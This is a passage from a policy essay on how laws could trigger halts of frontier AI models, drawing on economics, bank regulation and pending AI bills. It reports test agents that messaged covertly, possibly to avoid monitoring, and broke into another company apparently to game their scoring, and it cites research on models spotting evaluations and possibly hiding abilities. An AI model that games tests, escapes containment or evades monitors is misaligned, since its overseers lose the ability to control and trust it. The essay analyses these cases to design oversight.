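Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice mainly as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the drafters do this before anyone acts, while a standard leaves it to a judge or official afterward. If millions of people face the same situation, drafters can work out the answer once for everyone, which is why traffic law sets so many numerical limits. If a situation arises once in twenty years and looks different each time, drafters will spend most of their effort on cases that never happen, so it takes less work to wait for a real case and judge that one.

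Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can be crude, like a speed limit that binds a careful driver on an empty road, but drafters can also give it many exceptions. An official can likewise apply a standard crudely, for example by fining everyone who drives faster than 65. A trigger for halting an AI model therefore doesn't have to be a single number. Congress could combine several tests and exceptions, though that would take more drafting and create more parts that go out of date.

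Kaplow's reasoning seems to favor a standard for AI emergencies, because they have been rare so far and the next one may not resemble the attack on Hugging Face. If Congress had written a list of dangerous events in 2024, it would probably have included help with biological weapons and left out hundreds of test agents breaking into another company.

Two features of the problem weaken this conclusion. First, judges can take months to apply a standard to a car accident, whereas the Secretary of Commerce might have an afternoon to apply one to a frontier model. Experts have much less time to think during an attack than two years before it, so waiting saves less effort than it appears to. Second, halts may be rare, but developers decide every week how to train, contain and release their models, and a clear trigger could affect those decisions even if no model ever set it off. Kaplow's analysis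 accounts for this second point, observing that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

### Why an official may not act when the time comes

Kaplow's comparison mostly concerns the cost of working out the right answer. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that an official who always knows the right answer can still get worse results than a fixed rule would. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this work on what economists call the time consistency problem.

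"Rules Rather than Discretion," a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better for everyone if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not build levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there anyway, and army engineers then put up the levees. The government does what is best at each step, but the town still ends up in the wrong place. A law against building there would have prevented this.

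In their two-period version of the problem, people first choose some behavior x₁, and the government later chooses a policy π₂. An official who decides only when the time comes treats x₁ as settled and picks the best π₂ given what people have already done. The best plan made in advance also counts the effect of π₂ on x₁, because people act on what they expect the government to do. The difference between the two calculations is a single extra term:

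(how much x₁ changes when people expect a different π₂) × (how much that change in x₁ is worth to society)

If either factor is zero, the official loses nothing by deciding late. Otherwise, deciding late gives a worse result even if the official shares the public's goals, looks ahead and makes no mistakes. Kydland and Prescott attributed this to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how their choices affected earlier behavior.

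The same could happen with a power to halt an AI model. Suppose the Secretary promises to suspend any model that shows signs of escaping its developer's control. Hospitals and the developer expect her not to follow through, so hospitals adopt the model without keeping a backup and the developer spends less on containing it. When the signs appear, a halt would disrupt thousands of hospitals, and a conscientious Secretary might decide that the disruption would be worse than the risk. Had everyone believed her, hospitals would have kept their backups and a halt would have caused little disruption.

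How well this transfers depends on that first factor. A developer racing its rivals might release its model on the same day regardless of what it expected the Commerce Department to do. Hospitals and banks seem more likely to respond, since they already plan for power cuts and would probably plan for halts they believed could really happen.

An official may also hold back from ordering a halt because she fears being blamed for it. Her goals then differ from the public's, unlike in the flood plain example, but a rule can help with both problems.

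### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, halting a model costs $10 billion, and leaving a dangerous one running costs $1 trillion. A rule requires halting any model that fails a certain test. The test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones.

Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous. The rule halts 160 of them, at a cost of 1,600, and misses 40, at a cost of 40,000. It also halts 980 of the 9,800 harmless models, which costs another 9,800. The total is 51,400, or 5.14 per model.

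Suppose an official who has better evidence, and is willing to use it, decides instead of the rule. She halts 95% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. The 190 dangerous models she halts add 1,900 to the total loss, the ten she misses add 10,000, and the 490 harmless models she halts add 4,900, so the average loss per model falls to 1.68. If all officials performed this well, there would be no reason to prefer the rule.

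A more reluctant official has the same evidence but won't halt a model unless she is at least 30% sure it is dangerous. Her evidence flags 680 models, 190 of them dangerous, so even a flagged model has only a 28% chance of being dangerous, and she never halts any. All 200 dangerous models keep running, and the average loss is 20, twice the loss from halting every model.

| Who decides | Dangerous models halted | Harmless models halted | Average cost per model |
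|---|---|---|---|
| Rule tied to the test | 80% | 10% | 5.14 |
| Well-informed, willing official | 95% | 5% | 1.68 |
| Official who needs 30% certainty | 0% | 0% | 20.00 |
| Nobody: every model is halted | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

When Congress passes the law, it does not know which official will hold the power. If the chance that the official is reluctant to use it is q, the average loss from relying on officials is 1.68(1 − q) + 20q. This equals the rule's 5.14 when q is 3.46 ÷ 18.32, or about 19%. Above that, the rule has the lower average loss, even though its test is worse than the official's evidence.

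The result depends heavily on how many dangerous models the test catches. If developers learn to train models that pass it, and it catches only 60% of dangerous ones, the rule's cost rises to 9.10. The rule would then be worth having only if the chance of a reluctant official exceeded about 41%.

The cost of a halt matters even more. With these numbers, an official who wanted the lowest average cost would halt any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. Waiting for 30% makes sense only if a halt costs 300. The reluctant official may be timid, or she may be right that everyone has come to depend on the model. If a halt does cost 300, the rule does very badly, at 38.2 per model, because it keeps halting harmless models. A supporter of the rule would answer, as Kydland and Prescott might, that the cost would have stayed near 10 if people had expected the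 rule to apply. An opponent would say that people now depend on the model, whatever the cause. Arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement, which is probably the deepest one about mandated halts.

Congress could combine a rule with official judgement by requiring a halt whenever a model fails the test and letting the official halt other models on her own evidence. If her mistakes are independent of the test's, the expected loss is 1.82 with a willing official and 5.14 with a reluctant one. This is better than relying on the official alone if the chance of a reluctant one is above about 1%. The gain would be smaller if the official and the test depended on the same data from the same company, which could easily be the case.

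### Letting officials override a rule at a price

A strict rule will sometimes require something absurd, and people may then break it or repeal it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) models a way around this. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and it can overrule him only at some loss to itself. In ordinary years the loss outweighs the benefit of overruling him, so he keeps inflation low and everyone expects him to. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the loss, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government gets most of the benefit of a firm commitment and still has some flexibility in a crisis.

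A statute could require an AI halt after a failed test but let the Secretary cancel it if she signs and publishes her reasons, sends them to Congress and gets a second agency's agreement. These requirements must be politically burdensome enough to deter her from canceling halts out of convenience, but not so burdensome that she lets a halt stand when the test is plainly wrong.

In the worked example, the right price for canceling a halt is very small. Suppose a model fails the test but the official's own evidence clears it. The chance of danger is then about 0.9%, so canceling the halt avoids a loss of 10 but adds an expected loss of about 8.5. An honest official would gain only 1.5 from canceling, and a price above that would deter her. If a halt caused a loss of 50, she would gain more than 40, and the right to cancel would be worth having.

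Someone also has to enforce the penalty, and critics of similar schemes for central banks have pointed out that the government enforcing it faces the same temptation as the banker. A president who wants the halt canceled is unlikely to punish the Secretary for canceling it, so the penalty would then depend on Congress, the courts or the press.

### The bank law that forces regulators to act

American banking law has used rules of this kind since 1991. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let failing institutions stay open, and losses grew. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital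 nor corrected the cause of the problem. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks.

GAO told Congress that regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. It recommended a "tripwire system". The 37 cases are about 51% of the total, far above the 19% in the worked example, but the auditors were judging banks already in trouble, and with hindsight.

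Congress responded that December with a procedure called prompt corrective action. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sorts banks into five categories by their capital, with more severe consequences at each lower level. Regulators set most of the boundaries. On the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its assets, a bank currently needs 5% to count as well capitalized and 4% to count as adequately capitalized. Below 4% it is undercapitalized, and below 3% it is significantly undercapitalized. For the lowest category, "critically undercapitalized", Congress required a boundary of at least 2% of assets, and the regulators chose 2%.

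Some consequences apply automatically. A bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. Once it is undercapitalized, it has to limit its growth and, generally within 45 days, submit a plan to restore its capital. The regulator generally has 60 days to act on the plan. If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, the regulator must take at least one action from a list that includes forcing it to sell shares, shrink or dismiss executives.

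Once a bank falls to the lowest capital level, "critically undercapitalized", the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, which takes control away from its owners. The regulator can do something else only if it records why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agrees. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a solvent, recovering bank, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they do not expect it to fail. This is close to Lohmann's scheme, because officials can depart from the rule, but only if they document their reasons, repeat the decision and take personal responsibility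 for it.

The financial crisis of 2008 was the first real test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the procedure for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of the bank's assets, those losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through it.

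The main reason was that capital falls late, usually after bad loans, weak earnings and poor management, and by then the bank may be past saving. GAO tested other measures, including loan quality and how easily a bank could raise cash, and found that they were important predictors of failure. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec 2016) later proposed a similar early warning, a ratio that compares a bank's cushion against losses with its bad loans.

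Regulators could have acted earlier, since the statute does not restrict their other powers. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or the procedure began. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a joint review by the agencies' own inspectors general, was less critical. It concluded that regulators had implemented the procedure properly, and blamed the limits of relying on capital and the sudden severity of the downturn.

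The rule did worse in the bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized until depositors pulled out $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed it the next day. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds it planned to hold to maturity by about $15 billion, nearly as much as all its capital, but accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital figure. The procedure never began there or at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had spotted weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to add triggers that do not depend on capital.

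This history supports the commitment argument and also shows its weak point. Regulators with discretion tended to wait in the 1980s, in 2008 and in 2023, so the fear of reluctant officials is well founded. But the rule Congress wrote to overcome that reluctance used a measure that moved too late in 2008 and did not move at all at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank could also affect this measure through its choice of accounting treatment, and an AI trigger that relies on tests the developer runs could have a similar weakness.

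Counting failures probably makes the procedure look worse than it is. If the rule works as Kydland and Prescott would predict, its main benefit is that banks keep more capital to avoid triggering the procedure, and such banks never appear in a study of failed ones. Regulators told GAO that the procedure encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. A 2001 study by the economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law took effect, without taking on more credit risk to compensate. The economy was also recovering in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

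### Building capacity first

If good triggers are so hard to choose, Congress could prepare the government to act and leave the rules for later. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argue for this in *Radical Optionality*. They assume that within ten years AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, that some government oversight will become unavoidable, and that building the capacity to provide it takes years.

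Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparation. Developers would report to a federal agency on their models and security, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. The government would test models, set voluntary security standards, and pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. The costs would fall mainly on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock accept that most of this money might be wasted, because they think the stakes are high enough that even a 5% chance of helping would justify it.

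Their case against early rules is partly historical. In 1992 Congress regulated digital home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. They think DeepSeek's cheap models would have made that cutoff useless within months. They would let an agency define which models a law covers, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. They also like "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs, so they object more to fixing details early than to triggers themselves.

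The worked example gives them some support. The official who needs 30% certainty never acts because her evidence leaves her at 28%. If a better-staffed agency cut its false alarms from 5% of harmless models to 4%, a flagged model would have a 33% chance of being dangerous, and she would act. Some reluctance comes from a lack of good evidence, and hiring better people would fix that. But no evidence would persuade an official who thought the danger was a hoax.

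Their list doesn't include a power to order a halt. They note that emergency powers used to be central to writing on AI governance because an escaped model would call for quick executive action. They left out the expansion of powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry, because governments can abuse them. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which involved the kind of power that a real emergency might require. Their caution is understandable, but without a power to order a halt, an agency with excellent evidence that a model was dangerous could still need a new statute, or an old one written for something else, to stop it.

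Libertarians worry that a government with more capacity will find reasons to use it too soon. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the essay, concedes that he cannot rule out abuse. He and Winter rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but White House oversight would do little if the White House were misusing the power. One reader replied that the government could lose the capacity itself, because in June the Supreme Court had let the president dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and expert staff are hard to keep in a politically controlled agency. Another thought that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem.

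Waiting is also risky, according to people who favor strict rules now. Winter and Bullock answer that governments predict technology badly, that rules are hard to undo, and that their own measures could pass soon while a moratorium could not. They argue that even supporters of a moratorium should back these measures in the meantime. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), they also discussed the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. The same concern applies to mandated halts, since someone has to know whether the trigger has occurred.

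Their essay also addresses democratic legitimacy. They admit that letting agencies write and change rules quickly gives the public less say, and they propose limiting what agencies may do and keeping elected officials in charge of them. They add that an unprepared government might panic and take over AI development completely, which would be far less democratic. That is a fair argument for preparing, though a government with a well-staffed agency could also panic.

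*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) formalizes the case for waiting by modeling a central bank that can adopt a permanent rule now or decide again next year. In the paper's numerical example, the rule is better than permanent discretion in every state of the economy, but the bank keeps its discretion about 30% of the time because it can adopt the rule later. When the variance of economic shocks is 10% higher, the figure rises to about 35%. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, as Winter and Bullock also say about AI.

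But in the model, uncertainty also makes a government reluctant to give up a rule once it has one, so the arrangement it starts with tends to last. A Congress that begins with discretion may keep it long after a rule would be better. Waiting is also less valuable if a rule becomes harder to adopt later, as it may with AI. If hospitals, banks and the army come to depend on frontier models by 2029, a mandated halt will be much more disruptive, and Congress will face the same problem as a government whose citizens have already built houses on a flood plain.

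## What should set the power off: computing thresholds, tests and incidents

Bank capital turned out to be a poor warning sign, but Congress has no measure of an AI model's danger with even that long a track record. The bills of 2025 and 2026 therefore use a mixture of the computing power used to train a model, the money it cost and earned, its test results, and the harm it has already done. The choice matters for the third premise because a condition constrains an official only if someone else can check whether it has been met.

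Whether a law covers a company depends mostly on size and money. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could give orders about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the bills would halt a model just for being large.

| Measure | Who knows first | When they know | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Before training starts | Smaller models can be as capable |
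| Training cost and revenue | The developer | Cost during training, revenue after the year ends | New models and new companies have no revenue yet |
| Capability tests | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer | Often weeks before release | Results are unclear, or the model behaves differently when tested |
| Incidents | The developer or the victim | Hours to months after the harm begins | The harm has already happened |

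### Counting operations and dollars

A developer decides how much computing power to use before it starts training, and a company that rents it the chips can confirm the figure. The FRONTIER Act can therefore apply as soon as a developer begins training a large enough model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced that September, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, such thresholds are easier to observe than a model's abilities, but better training methods can make a model more capable without more computing power, and some risky models may fall below the threshold.

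Both problems were visible in 2025. DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model behind that January's fall in technology shares, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Both examples show that computing power is an unreliable guide to ability, which the threshold is supposed to capture, though neither shows that a small model is dangerous.

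The gap will probably widen. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026, a developer could match its performance two years later with an eighth as many. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the slow end of its range, the developer would need only about a third as many.

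The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars. The text before the U.S. House covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the current American price of cloud computing. As that price falls, a model needs more computing to reach the threshold. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's widely used H100. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $174 million, and the Act would cover the model. If the price halved, the same run would cost about $87 million and the Act would not cover it, even though the model would be no safer.

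The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. This protects small businesses, a reasonable political choice that voters can hold members of Congress accountable for. But a laboratory that has spent $1 billion on a model and sold nothing would be exempt. A company that only publishes its model's weights for download would probably be exempt too, because the Act covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar.

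The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum revenue for emergency orders, so the Secretary could suspend a start-up's model. Its revenue tests apply to other duties. According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent assessor. A start-up below those thresholds would not need an assessor, who might otherwise warn the Secretary about its model.

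### Testing what a model can do

Ideally, the power would be triggered by what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers set and publish their own risk thresholds and test their models against them, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy run the testing. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but they wouldn't have to pass, so a model with alarming results could still be released.

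The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would come closer to a real trigger. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would check models before release for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do these checks.

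Even a good tester may not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction, though it had not concluded that the model could. A company can choose to be cautious when it is unsure, but a statute has to specify whether the government may act on the same uncertainty. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to find that a model presents a catastrophic risk, so she would have a weak basis for an order if she had only failed to rule one out.

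A model may also recognize a test. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. This does not prove that models change their behavior when they spot a test, but a model that can spot a test could hide an ability during it. As the earlier worked example showed, a fixed rule performs much worse when its test misses more of the dangerous models.

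A developer has a harder time training a model to pass a secret test, which is one reason the Hawley-Blumenthal program would classify some of its tests. But outsiders cannot check a secret test. If the Energy Department told Congress that a model had failed one, most members and the developer's customers would have to take the department's word.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, thinks testing before release is important but insufficient, and wants companies to report harmful events after release as well, Biometric Update reported. The Hugging Face attack is another reason not to rely on tests alone, because it began during a capability test, and a rule triggered by the test's results would have taken effect only after the attack. The American AI Security Act would not have prevented it either, since a review before release does not address what a model does while it is still inside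 the company.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security act only when she determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident can be unintended model conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It can also be interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, concealment of the model's abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

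Requiring an incident constrains the official more than requiring a forecast, because the official can't act on suspicion alone. The FRONTIER Act sets a higher level of harm, but the Secretary of Commerce need only find a risk of it. If a model had shown that it could disable a regional power grid but hadn't yet done so, the Secretary of Commerce could stop it, while the Secretary of Homeland Security might have to wait for an incident.

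The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million may have little effect, even though they look like a firm rule. Damage on that scale can take months to add up, and doctors may need longer to establish whether patients died because a hospital's software failed. An official in a hurry would instead use the loss-of-control definition, which has no minimum harm. Read literally, it could cover an AI sales assistant that gives customers discounts its operator never approved. The official's order would still have to be "proportionate", so she could hardly shut down a whole model over a few discounts. But proportionality is a standard, not a firm rule, so the limit would again depend on her judgment and a court's.

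The Act asks the department to consider graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, such as slowing a model down or disabling one ability. But that language covers only what companies must be technically able to do, and the Secretary still can't give an order until an incident has happened. Lieu and Moran could fix this by letting her order the mildest of these measures on evidence of a credible risk, while reserving shutdowns for actual incidents.

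### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Members of Congress cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. However, the bill is poorly suited to that attack.

The behavior itself would probably qualify. There is no sign that OpenAI meant its models to break into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the test was scored. This looks like a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The messages might also count as concealment if the agents were using the board to avoid monitoring.

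It is less clear that the Act covers the models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude one of the models because it was unreleased. The Act's text is more ambiguous. It defines "covered technology" only by training cost and puts the condition about third parties in the definition of the company. On one reading, OpenAI's sales of other models bring the company under the Act, which then applies to every OpenAI model that cost enough to train. On another, a company is covered only for the particular system it sells. The second reading would exclude the unreleased model and also GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not exist in 2025 and so had no revenue that year.

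The biggest obstacle is that an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The Act defines it as structured testing in a "controlled environment". The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left that environment, and that nobody would call a break-in at another company a test. OpenAI could reply that, under the Act, a controlled environment distinguishes red-teaming from other structured testing, so structured testing outside such an environment must be possible and is also exempt. OpenAI's argument fits the text better, but the government's is closer to what the sponsors wanted. A judge could accept either, which is a serious flaw in a trigger that officials may have to apply within hours.

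The FRONTIER Act fits the attack better. It covers a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, so it would apply even if no one outside OpenAI could use the model. Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents", including any loss of control. The Act exempts tests only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception. In a press release from Rep. Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor of the bill, called the escape from OpenAI's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

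An emergency order would have been harder to justify than a report. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to find that agents able to break into one company posed a foreseeable and material risk of a far more damaging attack. She might well have concluded that they did, since so many had joined in without permission, but another Secretary could have disagreed on the same evidence.

One good reason to treat tests differently is that developers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and they would look less hard for it if every success could lead to a shutdown order. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines an "adverse AI incident" to include scheming, loss of control and attempts at either, without excluding tests, so a competent red team could produce several in a week. This broad definition does little harm there, because the Energy Department would use it to decide what to test for and the bill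 contains no shutdown power. It would do much more harm in the Kill Switch Act.

A better exclusion would cover only what a model does inside systems that the tester owns or has permission to attack. If the model reached any other system, that would count as an incident. The Hugging Face attack would therefore have counted, but ordinary red-teaming would not. The rule would also give developers a reason to spend more on containment, which is better than giving them a reason to stop testing.

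### How soon the news arrives

Officials can't respond to an incident until they hear about it, and reporting deadlines vary widely. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's current law also allows 15 days for critical safety incidents. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting this to 48 hours, according to the non-profit news organization CalMatters. The panel also proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Without the shorter deadline, that power would be of little use against a three-day attack, because officials might not hear about the attack until it was over.

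In the text before the U.S. House, the FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

If the reporting clock for the July attack had started on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the agents to itself, a report would have been due by 22 July under the California proposal, 23 July under the FRONTIER Act and 4 August under the Kill Switch Act. Even the earliest of these dates is nine days after the attack ended. The government cannot issue an order until the incident has been detected and reported and officials have decided what to do, and faster reporting shortens only one of those steps.

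Shorter deadlines would still help, because an attack may continue after the developer knows about it. But the 15-day clock starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. The FRONTIER Act starts the clock when a developer learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under that rule, a company couldn't gain time by ignoring facts it already had, but it could by never collecting them.

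Victims may learn of an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but the department would have to review only the reports that come from developers. Large developers would also have to register and name three people the department can contact. With those contacts, an official who read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July could have called every large developer that afternoon and asked it to check its logs. The Act doesn't require officials to call or companies to answer quickly, but the sponsors could add both duties. The Kill Switch Act has no register, but it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony, which is slower than calling.

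The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit for assessors' referrals also does less to ensure speed than it suggests, because the clock starts only when an assessor reaches a conclusion, and assessors need to report only once every six months unless something changes. If Congress passed the Act at the end of 2026, there might be no assessor in place until the middle of 2028. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire an assessor. Assessors who depend on developers for work may also be reluctant to report problems. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies, CalMatters reported. The California panel suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies, which would remove much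 of that pressure.

Even when a company reports an incident promptly, the government depends heavily on the company's account of what happened. A separate bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a federal board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings, which should make engineers more willing to talk. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation, so it could not help in the first hours. Its findings would be useful later, when Congress or an agency had to decide whether the trigger had worked.

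### Who may move the line

Whatever measure a statute uses will go out of date. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of the models it covers, but Congress must pass a joint resolution before the change takes effect. Like a bill, a joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so even the 56 Democrats elected in November would need four Republicans. This process gives the new definition the same democratic authority as the old one, but the old one might remain in force for years. The bill sets no deadline for a vote, although the testing program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

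The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security wide discretion over its thresholds. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of the Act becoming law and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses, national security, what the models can do and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. Nothing requires the Secretary to keep the Act's figures of $100 million and $500 million, so they could change within the first 90 days.

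This would let the law keep up with the technology, but it would also let the Secretary set some of the conditions that are supposed to constrain her. She could raise the threshold until the Act covered nobody if she thought AI risk was a hoax, or lower it to cover a start-up she disliked, although she would still need an incident before she could order anything. The rule would be public and a court could review it, but the statute gives the court few standards for judging it.

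The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. She must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for her decision. New thresholds must cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, and they take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The ban on lowering thresholds protects against officials expanding their own power. But as training methods improve, dangerous models will need fewer operations, so the threshold will probably need to fall. The Under Secretary must consider these advances in efficiency but cannot lower the threshold in response.

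The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission may raise or lower that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Congress could not copy this procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that legislators cannot block an agency's decision by a vote that bypasses the president.

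Congress could instead set a range. It might start the threshold at 10²⁶ and let the Under Secretary move it between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, with published reasons each time. The tariff law in *J.W. Hampton* limited the president in this way. Congress would have approved every threshold an official could choose, and no official could exempt the whole industry or cover every university laboratory. If the eight-month estimate is right, the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a little over two years, so Congress would have to vote on the range again about once each two-year term. That is a lot to ask of Congress, but missing one vote would leave the law only somewhat out of date, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a vote for every adjustment.

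A law can set a range for a number, but not for a definition like that of a covered incident. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary redefine which companies and models it covers, but not what counts as an incident. If a court decided that the exclusion for structured testing covered the next escape from a laboratory, fixing the definition would take a new law, because the department could not do it in the annual update.

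## Licences and mandated halts: laws under which inaction means no

Tests and incidents often leave officials unsure whether a model is dangerous. Under a licensing regime or a mandated halt, the model does not keep running while they hesitate, as it would under an emergency-order power. Legislators also decide more in advance than they do when they grant an emergency power, which should strengthen the claim that later decisions are the legislature's. But officials still make many of the decisions, and the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 vary considerably in how many they leave to them.

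### How a nuclear licence works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence. A company that wants one applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a detailed analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents. The company has to make the case, so if its evidence leaves the Commission in doubt, the Commission refuses the licence. The Commission's engineers review the application, a separate committee of experts advises on it, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. The Commission may approve the plant only if it would give "adequate protection" to the public.

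Some of the licence's conditions are mandated halts. If both emergency generators at a typical plant stop working, the operators have two hours to get one running again. If they can't, they must shut down the reactor within the next six hours. No official has to order the shutdown, and the Commission keeps inspectors at every plant who would notice if the operators ignored the condition.

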